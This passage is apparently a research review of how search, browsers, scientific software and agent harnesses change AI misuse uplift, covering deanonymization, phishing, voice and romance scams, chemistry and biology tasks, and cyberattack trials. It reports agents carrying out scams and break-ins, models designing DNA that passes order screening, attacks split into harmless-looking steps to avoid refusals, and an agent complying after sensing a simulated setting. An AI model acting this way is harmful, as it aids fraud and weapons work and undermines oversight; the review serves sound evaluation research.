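A search tool can also help identify anonymous people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, removed the names and links, and asked an agent with web search to identify them. The agent correctly identified 226 (67%), named the wrong person for 25 and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The test did not include a comparison without search, and the researchers say they can't easily separate the model's contribution from the search engine's.

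Their other experiments do separate the parts. In one, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The simplest method compared attributes such as employers and cities, without a language model. A better one picked the closest match using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. In the full system, one model chose from the 100 closest matches and a stronger model checked the choice.

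| Method | People found when 90% of guesses are right | People found when 99% of guesses are right |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing attributes | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then reasoning by models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The 41-point gain in the last column comes from adding a model's reasoning to a search tool, rather than from adding a tool to a model. Nobody tested reasoning without the search, which would have required a model to read all 89,000 profiles for each person. The two depend on each other at this scale because the search cuts the candidates to a number that a model can read, and the model picks out the right one much more reliably than the search can.

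The percentages probably overstate how often people who want to stay anonymous would be identified. Everyone in these tests had publicly linked their accounts, and Lermen and colleagues expect such people to be easier to identify than average. The tests also measured only identification, which is a preparatory step for fraud.

### Emails written for one person

In spear phishing, a fraudster tailors a deceptive message to its recipient. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude only each recipient's address and had them write such emails. Sixty people, 33 in academic research and 27 in other jobs, read the emails written for them and said in a survey what they would do.

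| Model | Would click the link | Would reply | Would move it to spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 10.0% | 1.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o with search | 20.0% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Claude without search | 21.7% | 10.0% | 40.0% |
| Claude with search | 26.7% | 6.7% | 23.3% |

GPT-4o's click rate was 10 percentage points higher with search (six more people), and Claude's was 5 points higher (three more people). Either gain could be due to chance, because the 95% intervals are about −3 to 23 points and −10 to 20 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. A fraudster can also use a reply, and counting replies along with clicks reduces Claude's gain to one person.

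The extra clicks came mainly from people who doubted the email was genuine. With GPT-4o, the number who would have clicked despite doubts rose from two without search to eight with it, while the number who would have clicked believing the email was genuine stayed at four. Some of the doubters may have been curious, and people who click out of curiosity seem less likely to type in a password.

The abstract gives a larger figure, that agents boosted the click rate "by 46.67%", but this is the click rate itself for one type of email, which Claude wrote using search while posing as someone from a different institution. There is no version of that email written without search to compare it with. There is also no comparison for emails asking for login details, because the models refused to write them without web access. GPT-4o and Claude wrote them with search, so search changed whether these two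 models complied, in addition to any effect on their ability.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, measured real clicks. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly assigned each to one of four groups:

| Email | Clicked |
|---|---|
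| Control: ordinary spam, toned down to pass filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

GPT-4o used a search tool to research the participants, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The research was accurate and useful for 88% of them and described the wrong person for 4%. Participants had given their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made the research easier.

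Nobody in this trial received an AI email written without search, so the 42-point gap between the AI emails and the control combines the effects of the writing quality, the personal details and the choice of subject. The experts' result suggests that the details may not have mattered much. All 25 or so people in that group got the same email about research jobs, which was tailored only to their being students or researchers, and it did as well as the individually tailored ones. However, about 40% of the people in the AI groups who gave their reasons said that personalisation had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group.

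The groups were so small that, despite the tie, the true difference between AI and experts could be about 28 points in either direction. An earlier trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), found that experts did much better, with click rates of up to 79% compared with 44% for GPT-4. The journal version of the later trial, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same group results and adds no second test.

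The best estimate of what search adds to real phishing comes from a much larger trial, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). The researchers emailed about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Openly released models, running on the researchers' own machines, read the top five search results for each person's address, compiled a profile and wrote an email. These emails had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.9% for generic emails, and it made little difference whether a person or a model wrote the generic ones. The generic emails written by models are close to a test of the models without tools, so search added roughly 6 percentage points.

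The comparison is not a perfect ablation because the emails also differed in subject and apparent sender, and the researchers hand-picked the most convincing generic email. Search also depends on people having usable public information, and only 3,310 did. Those with a low to medium amount of information clicked most often.

Emails that humans had researched and written individually had a click rate of 24.2%, far higher than the models' emails, but they take much longer to produce. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes per person to do the same work by hand. At that speed, a click rate of 24.2% means about 2 hours 20 minutes of work per click. Czybik and colleagues' AI system cost about 3 cents per email, or about 30 cents per click. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different trials. It suggests that a fraudster with one valuable target would still do better writing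 by hand, while one with thousands would use the model.

### Phone scams

*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) tested whether an agent could carry out a whole scam, including the theft. The researchers gave GPT-4o a live voice connection and five functions for controlling a browser, then ran five scams five times each on real websites. The agent succeeded in 9 of 25 runs (36%). It stole a Gmail login in three of five attempts but completed a bank transfer in only one of five. That transfer took 26 browser actions and about three minutes, and cost $2.51. For many of the scams, most failures came from mishearing a username or password.

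A researcher played a gullible victim in every call, so the results don't show whether the agent could have persuaded anyone. The experiment also didn't test the agent without tools, and without a browser it would have scored zero however well it talked. The experiment shows that a 2024 model could combine a conversation with the actions needed to take money, but it doesn't measure how many more people would lose money if fraudsters had such an agent.

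*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tests persuasion, which Fang and colleagues left out. Participants played company employees and answered calls without being told that the callers were AI. The secrets they protected were fictitious, which solved the ethical problem but meant that they had nothing of their own to lose. The test had no comparison condition without tools, which would make little sense for a phone call.

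### A week of messages

Some frauds need weeks of conversation before the victim sends any money. In romance-baiting, the fraudster befriends or courts a victim and then recommends a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested how well an agent could build a victim's trust. For seven days, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

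The agent persuaded ten participants (46%) to install the app it recommended, and the human partners persuaded four (18%). Participants also gave the agent higher trust scores. With so few people, the difference in installations is significant in an exact paired test only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the agent's. The agent and the human partners also recommended different apps, and ten other people dropped out before the end. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and the researchers expect real scammers to do better.

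The agent's harness kept notes on earlier days, paced its replies like a person's and restarted the conversation after a silence. Gressel and colleagues thought a plain chatbot would quickly give itself away by answering instantly and never writing first. That is plausible, but they did not test an agent without these functions. Their trial compared an agent with a person doing the same job, so it is evidence that software might replace some scam workers, but it does not measure how much the tools contributed.

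### Simulated fraud and unreliable judges

Simulated tasks let researchers study fraud without real victims. In the fraud part of the International Network's joint exercise, Seah and colleagues gave two models, one larger than the other, nearly 80 tasks in each of nine languages, using only simulated tools. Averaged over models and languages, the agents behaved safely in about 35% of runs, usually by refusing.

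The other 65% is not a success rate for fraud, because an agent failed even if it carried out only part of a harmful task, and some tasks tested hijacking instead of misuse. In a few runs the agent appeared to realise that the setting was simulated, which may have made it more willing to comply. The exercise did not include a comparison without tools. Pass rates were much higher in the Network's earlier test of plain conversation, but the models and tasks were different, so the gap can't be attributed to tools.

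The exercise also tested whether models could do the scoring. Across the fraud and data-leak tasks, one judge model disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless, and they sometimes passed agents that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question.

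Such errors shrink a measured tool effect. If a judge makes the same kinds of error in both conditions, then

measured difference = true difference × (share of harmful runs caught − share of harmless runs wrongly flagged)

Suppose a tool raises the true rate of harmful behaviour from 20% to 60%, and the judge catches 70% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The measured rates would be 18% and 44%, so the measured effect would be 26 percentage points instead of 40. The judge's error rates may also differ between conditions. Seah and colleagues found more disagreement over agents than the earlier exercise had found over conversations. If a judge misses more harm in an agent's long record than in a short chat, the measured effect would be even smaller.

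### Does moving money set the limit?

One objection is that these tools matter little, because fraudsters already have plenty of convincing messages and struggle mainly to get money out and hide it. The best evidence on this point comes from Gressel and colleagues' interviews with 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Once workers there have won a victim's trust, they hand the victim over to senior specialists, who take the money. Others run the fake investment sites and launder the proceeds. Insiders consistently described this work as too important to leave to software.

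According to the same interviews, 87% of the staff in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar made contact with victims and built trust. The remaining 13% managed the operation, took the money, laundered it and ran the technology. These staff numbers don't show which stage limits how much fraud a syndicate can commit, because it would hire only as many people to write messages as its specialists could keep up with.

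Suppose, with invented figures, that the message writers pass 100 trusting victims a month to the specialists, who can handle 120. An agent that doubled the number passed on to 200 would raise the number of thefts by only 20%. The objection is right that a large rise in clicks or trust need not produce an equally large rise in losses. But the syndicate could also pick the richest 120 of the 200, or keep the number of victims the same and employ far fewer people.

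Conversation and payment are also less separate than the objection implies. Victims of romance-baiting transfer the money themselves after further persuasion, so better conversation could help scammers at that stage too. Labour savings were still mostly hypothetical when Gressel and colleagues did their interviews. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model, though this price difference shrinks as models get cheaper.

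## Databases, design software and laboratory tools in chemistry and biology

Nobody can ethically test whether a tool helps people make chemical or biological weapons, so evaluators test individual steps, usually with harmless substances. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an early example, in which an outside tester connected GPT-4 to a web search and four chemistry tools. These tools searched scientific papers, looked up molecules, proposed feasible variations on a compound, and checked whether a supplier sold them. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found alternative chemicals that were for sale.

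The tester also ordered one of the chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the chemical arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not establish why. Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI, described a similar exercise with a harmful goal to the Financial Times (2023). GPT-4 suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. With plug-ins that gave it access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it also found a place to make the compound.

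These demonstrations showed that a 2023 model could use several scientific tools in sequence and get as far as choosing a supplier. They don't measure the effect of the tools, because OpenAI reports no matching attempt without them and no count of failures. Even one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The tester was an expert, and a chemist using the same programs by hand might have found the same chemicals more slowly.

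Most scientific tools are specialised forms of search, computation and action. Literature searches and databases supply published findings and records. Sequence software handles long strings in which one wrong character can spoil the result. Design programs propose or score molecules, proteins and DNA sequences. Ordering tools check catalogues and buy materials, and control software lets the model run laboratory equipment.

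### When chemistry tools help

Two research systems from the same period, ChemCrow and Coscientist, are now mainly of historical interest. ChemCrow gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools. Some of these were for safety checks, and anyone who builds their own version can leave them out. Coscientist could control a cloud laboratory, where machines run experiments for remote users. Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) point out in *ChemToolAgent* that the developers tested ChemCrow on only 14 tasks and Coscientist on only six.

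Yu and colleagues built a harness with 29 tools and compared it with the same models working alone:

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a molecule's notation into its standard name | 0% | 70% | 2% | 70% |
| Predicting side effects | 44% | 70% | 62% | 68% |
| Predicting the product of a reaction | 12% | 78% | 22% | 80% |
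| Suggesting how to make a compound | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| School and college exam questions | 80.5% | 71.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| College calculation questions | 60.7% | 60.1% | 60.7% | 65.9% |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5% | 33.8% | 52.3% | 45.9% |

The tools helped a great deal on most of the specialised tasks in the first four rows, which a dedicated program can largely carry out. Five of the six scores on the exam-style questions fell when the models had tools. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and reading their output distracted the models, and that some of the output contradicted what the models had learned in training. The harness also changed the models' instructions, so the tools may not have caused the whole drop.

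The results also depended on the quality of the tools. ChemCrow, tested on the same tasks, left both models at 2% on naming and cut Claude's score on side effects from 62% to 32%.

Designing a harmful compound is more like the specialised tasks than an exam, so the large gains on those tasks are probably the better guide to how much tools would help with misuse. However, when GPT-4o with tools failed a specialised task, it was nearly always because a tool had returned a wrong answer, which a chemist might notice but a novice probably wouldn't.

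### What 50 questions can establish

Newer models show less clear gains on general science questions. On Lee and colleagues' 50 graduate-level questions, GPT-5.2's score rose from 62% on its own to 68% in the ChemToolAgent harness and 70% in Biomni, gains of three and four correct answers.

Only the questions with different results in the two conditions count as evidence, and if the harness has no real effect, each of them is like a coin toss. Suppose ChemToolAgent gained three questions and lost none. Three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four, so this would be very weak evidence of an effect. A result with no changes in the other direction needs at least six gained questions to get below the usual 5% threshold, so a gain of less than 12 percentage points on 50 questions cannot be statistically significant.

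A test this small can establish only large effects, such as the drop in GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 78% to 48% with DrugAgent. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points would require about 430 questions, assuming the two conditions gave different results on a fifth of them. Even then, the test would measure the effect of a whole harness rather than of any one tool.

### Biology tests with the tool on and off

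The clearest recent comparison for a single tool comes from a harmless task. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) tested six systems on 120 requests for virus records from a public database, like those researchers make when tracking outbreaks or designing diagnostic tests. Each system was tested with and without gget virus, a program that turns a request into the correct database searches. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3% without the program. With it, every system scored above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%.

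The program therefore added at least 73 points for the weakest system and at most 8.4 for the strongest. The agents could already search the web and run code, so these figures measure the benefit of a specialised tool over general ones, as the Incalmo experiment did for break-ins. In one of the 360 runs meant to exclude the tool, GPT-5.5 found gget virus by itself and used it, and that was its only correct answer to that question.

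Luebbert's team helped develop the program, which is a reason for some caution. She expects its benefit to shrink as models learn to handle the database themselves. The requests were also for public records, and finding such records is a small part of any biological attack.

Other comparisons of models with and without tools showed a similar pattern. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) tested models on the roughly 1,900 biology research tasks in *LABBench2*, with and without web search and code execution. Tools helped substantially with finding facts in papers, patents and clinical trials. They also improved results on tasks involving DNA sequences and narrowed the gaps between models there. Retrieving information from specialised databases remained among the hardest tasks even with tools.

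Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested models on questions about specific papers, with and without a literature search tool. The tool raised scores sharply, and this was the only test in its group on which models reached human expert level. But Meta had loaded the tool with every paper needed to answer the questions, so the result is a best case. A real user would have to search among millions of irrelevant papers, some of them behind paywalls.

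### Agentic biosecurity tests

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge had rapidly become too easy for AI systems. Evaluators have responded with tasks that an agent must use software to complete.

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, describe three such tasks from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. They gave eight models a command line, Python and, depending on the task, web search or specialised software. Biologists with programming experience did the same tasks without AI:

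| Task | Experts' average score | Range of models' average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Design DNA fragments that join into a given sequence | 33% | 70% to 100% |
| Design fragments that pass the safety screening of DNA orders | 22% | 39% to 78% |
| Program a laboratory robot to join fragments | 20% | 51% to 100% |

The scores leave out refusals, and four of the eight models refused all or nearly all of the screening task. The experts may also have done worse than they would in their own work, because they had to solve the tasks by writing code, whereas many biologists would design fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. All the models had tools, so the gap between models and experts does not measure how much the tools contributed.

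Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, using harmless DNA from a commercial kit. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's programs, and all three attempts joined the DNA correctly, a result compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The model did better than in simulation, probably because a person kept returning error messages until the program ran. In simulation, the model had software for checking its work but did not always use it thoroughly, so giving a model a tool doesn't guarantee the full benefit.

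Another set of nine tasks, called ABLE, tests whether agents can use AI models built for protein design. In April 2026, SecureBio gave these tasks to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the attempts it didn't refuse, it did about as well as other leading models, but it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions. ABLE also doesn't test agents without the design software.

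OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for approved biology researchers, reports what the model adds to the software, the reverse of the usual comparison. In one test, the model has a computer and a browser and must find which of five candidate proteins binds to a target. A structure prediction program has already rated all five as likely to bind, so the model can't succeed by relying on the program alone. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and OpenAI treats a 50% success rate as the level of concern.

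A second test compared the model's DNA designs with those of a free program. The model's designs were significantly worse, so a malicious user would do better with the program for that task. A model that could run the program might match it, but this test did not measure that.

Of these evaluations, only the database, LABBench2 and Meta tests compare results with and without tools. Luebbert's test comes closest to isolating the effect of a single tool, while Laurent and colleagues switched on search and code execution together. ABC-Bench, ABLE and the GPT-Rosalind tests measure what a system can do with its tools. This helps in judging how dangerous the system is, but not in determining how much of its ability comes from the tools.

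### When a search finds the test's answers

A model with web access can sometimes raise its benchmark score by finding the answers online and copying them. Both questions and answers circulate on data-sharing sites, exam-preparation sites and forums.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether an agent finds test answers online, using six sets of mostly medical questions. They ran the agent Tongyi DeepResearch with and without web search, and used a second model to check whether the pages it visited contained the answers. On one set of exam questions, the agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of them, and it answered 97.5% of a subset of these correctly.

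On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, web search raised the score from 15.4% to 24.8%. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, so leaks probably account for less than half of the gain. The estimate assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally hard. This is doubtful, because an agent may search longer on hard questions and so find more leaks.

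Evaluators have several ways to prevent such leaks:

- They can run the agent in a sealed environment with a fixed library, as Meta did for its literature test. This also removes material that a real user could find, unless the library is very large.
- They can block sites known to host the test. Blocking only the main data-sharing sites is not enough, because the answers also appear on forums and exam sites.
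- They can keep a record of every search and page visited, and discard runs that found an answer. This depends on a good detector, and Wang and colleagues' missed about 17% of the leaks that human reviewers found in one set of questions.
- They can write new questions and keep them private. For one of its laboratory troubleshooting tests, OpenAI asked scientists to write up procedures they had used themselves and to change several steps in any that came from a publication.

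Private questions are the best of these for measuring the effect of search, because the agent can search the whole web without finding the answers. But they are expensive and must be kept private.

When a search tool finds dangerous information that is public but hard to locate, it has helped the user, and a test can fairly count that help. Finding the answer online distorts the result only when the question is meant to represent a problem that has no published answer.

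### Hands-on skill and materials

All of this matters less if a lack of information or designs is not what stops people from making such weapons. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 card that information is only one of the things needed, along with materials and laboratory equipment that are often hard to get. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks welcomed that point in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), and added that the model didn't seem to provide the scientific steps that come after acquiring materials.

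Tools that help with information and design can make a catastrophe more likely even when physical work is the main obstacle. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 20% chance of getting the information and design right and, if it does, a 5% chance of completing the physical work. Its overall chance of success is 1%. If tools raise the first figure to 80%, the overall chance rises to 4%. The tools make no difference if the group has no chance of completing the physical work.

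Tools may also reduce the physical work. A laboratory robot replaces some manual skill, and a contract laboratory can replace more. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment, a person still obtained the materials, told the model where each one was and put the finished DNA into bacteria to check it. The experiment shows only that a model can program one routine step of laboratory work.

Poor scientific judgement also limits agents. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Pathogen Genomic Surveillance*, agents usually found reasonable tools but often used them badly, for example by choosing the wrong threshold or comparing a sample with the wrong reference. High scores on computer tasks may therefore overstate how much a model would help in a laboratory. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a mid-2025 trial with real laboratory work, found a smaller effect than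 many experts had predicted.

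## What people achieve with chatbots and with agents

Most of the results so far come from models and agents working alone. A human uplift trial instead compares what people achieve with an AI system to what others achieve without one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that AI safety research should focus on these trials, because what matters is how much a model adds to the harm a user could already do with conventional tools.

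### How a human uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with a known level of skill, divide them into groups at random, and give every group the same tasks and time limit. Ideally, whoever scores the results doesn't know which group each person was in. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the AI.

Comparisons without random assignment are harder to interpret. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day hacking contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained a good deal from agents, while less skilled teams had weaker results. But if the teams chose whether to use an agent, the best-prepared ones may have been more likely to use one, and they might have done well without it.

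The control group usually has ordinary internet access, because a criminal would have it too. Researchers have to keep the group from using AI, including the AI-written summaries that search engines now show. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run uplift trials or were running them. One expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug elsewhere. Cheating shrinks the measured uplift. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses the AI and benefits as much as the group given it, a true uplift of 20 percentage points is measured as 15.

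A study can also use another model as its baseline. The developer Reflection compared how much its own model and Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline if criminals can already use it, but comparing two models can't show whether either is better than the internet alone. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the study had few participants and one extreme result, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

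Participants' skill with chatbots also matters. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a novice who has never used a chatbot may gain little from one, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Too short a time limit can also produce a floor effect.

### Why measuring tools takes three groups

A trial with two groups measures what an AI system adds as a whole. To find out what the tools add, researchers need at least three groups: one with the internet alone, one with a chatbot, and one with an agent built on the same model. Then:

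chatbot uplift = success with the chatbot − success with the internet alone

agent uplift = success with the agent − success with the internet alone

contribution of the tools = agent uplift − chatbot uplift

Researchers need the chatbot group to separate the effect of the tools from help the model could have given in conversation, and they need the internet group to tell whether the chatbot helped at all.

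The chatbot must also lack the tools under test. A researcher designing a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that the public chatbots could already run code and install Python software. The same model also refused more often after an update, so participants at different times would have received different help.

Few trials compare a control group, a chatbot group and an agent group. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, 15 were randomised trials comparing AI access with a control group, and the median study had 110 participants. A trial needs about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, or about 240 people for three groups. If the chatbot group succeeds 30% of the time and the agent group 40%, the trial needs about 350 people per group to have the same chance of detecting that difference.

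Such trials are also slow and expensive. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that Active Site's biology laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues' *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports an Amazon trial with three groups, but it doesn't compare a chatbot with an agent. One group never had a model, one had a model from the start, and one planned an attack without a model and then revised the plan with one. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compares people who had an AI assistant with four agents working alone on the same puzzles, but it has no group of people using an agent.

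### RAND's first cyber trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants included both novices and more technical people. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half had no AI. Participants had eight hours to work on challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Together, the challenges formed three complete attack chains.

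Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so any effect of AI on those chains would have been hard to detect. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this "limited evidence" that novices gain more, and found that the increases in whole-chain completion were generally not statistically significant.

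An 18-point gain can be very uncertain in a trial of this size. If half the participants were novices and half of those had AI, each group would have about 39 people. With completion rates near 50%, a rough 95% interval for the gain would run from −4 to 40 points. The interval for the 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be wider, from about −18 to 44.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think the chatbots gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than a steady advantage at every step. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Because the comparison includes only people who finished, it would understate the gain in speed if AI helped weaker people to finish and so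 added more slow finishers to the AI group's average.

Refusals also hindered participants. Half of the AI group received at least one refusal, and a fifth of the group needed three or more follow-up requests. Models without safeguards might therefore have helped them more.

### The retest with Claude Code

In June 2026, RAND published a retest of the same challenges using Claude Code, Anthropic's agent harness, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and model fees totaled less than $20. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge. A person stepped in only to work around processes that had stopped responding.

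RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that neither novices nor fairly technical users could manage in 2025. The retest is good evidence that a publicly available agent could carry out these attacks. Later models, such as the two that beat Zero Energy, have gone further.

The retest doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tools, because several things changed at once:

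| | First study | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Frontier models of August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of access | Chatbot, or no AI | Agent that writes and runs its own scripts |
| Who did the work | Novices and technical participants | The agent, with slight help from a person |
| Random assignment | Yes | No participants to assign |

Either the newer models or the tools could account for much of the gain. In Anthropic's tests on the Equifax copy, a newer model succeeded with a shell where an older one failed, and in the Incalmo experiments, a toolkit greatly improved the results of a single model. The agent also took over work that participants had done themselves. A person with a chatbot has to describe the problem, copy out the commands and report what happened, and may make a mistake at any step.

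The retest included no novices, so it doesn't measure how often novices succeed with agents. Some might fail to install the software, as RAND acknowledges, or give up when a process hangs. Others might do as well as the researchers, since the prompts required little knowledge.

RAND also saw one model use the progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. This is a realistic danger for a company that has only partly repaired a break-in, but in an experiment it makes the later run faster and cheaper than an attack on an untouched system would be.

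### Separating the model from the tools

A trial could separate the effect of tool access from the effect of a newer model by randomly assigning novices to five groups: the internet alone, a 2025 model as a chatbot, the same 2025 model as an agent, a 2026 model as a chatbot, and the same 2026 model as an agent. Every group would get the same challenges and eight hours to attempt them. The researchers would fix the model versions and reset the target machines before each attempt. They would also record refusals, since an agent may refuse less often than a chatbot built on the same model.

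Suppose 5% of people complete a challenge with the internet alone, and the other four groups have these invented success rates:

| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 10% | 30% |
| 2026 model | 25% | 90% |

In this example, comparing only the 2025 chatbot with the 2026 agent, as in RAND's two studies, would show a gain of 80 percentage points. Changing only the tools would add 20 points, and changing only the model would add 15. The remaining 45 appear only when both change, because the newer model uses the tools much better. The tools' contribution therefore depends on the model, at 20 points with the older one and 65 with the newer one.

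RAND could run part of this experiment without participants by testing Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in its first trial, in Claude Code on the same challenges, if the model is still available. If Opus 4.1 solved them all, the newer models could not have been essential, and if it failed, the tools alone would not have been enough. At the prices in the retest, this would cost very little compared with a trial involving hundreds of people.

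### Attacks split into harmless-looking steps

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues studied low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's code. They devised eight attack tasks that a novice might realistically try, split each into steps that look harmless on their own, and tested ten models on the steps. The models rarely refused, even though they recognised the safety concerns in a separate evaluation, and most produced working code.

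The researchers also ran a trial in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks, some with AI-generated code and some with only the internet. With the code, novices got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis treated each task as a separate small study and was less conclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would get further than one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues attribute this to having only eight tasks.

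Among people who worked with both a chatbot and an agent, weaker performers gained the most. Those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may be chance, since people who do badly on one task often do better on the next without any help.

These novices had to use the code themselves, so the figure of 0.88 steps is weak evidence of what they would achieve with an agent that could run and correct it.

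### Written help and laboratory work

Two trials with biology novices and mid-2025 models had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), participants worked on computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47, with science or engineering backgrounds, worked in just one of the two conditions.

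AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of incorrect ones.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, the models scored 60.5% and the novices with AI 42.2%. On a test of molecular biology, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. Novices with AI did better on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 27.8% against 21.1% for the best model alone. Involving a person can therefore lower scores as well as raise them, which is one reason an agent might achieve more than a novice with a chatbot.

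Participants in the AI condition could use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, as well as chatbots. AI made no clear difference on one set of virology tasks, where people with it scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. The researchers had given everyone the main paper for these tasks, and they suspect that this removed the models' advantage in finding it. However, they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

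In this study, 89.6% of the people with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards. This figure may overstate how easy it was, because someone can meet a refusal and not mention it.

The laboratory trial had a different outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's results for 153 novices, who spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to two groups. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other had the internet and leading models with their safety filters off.

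| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

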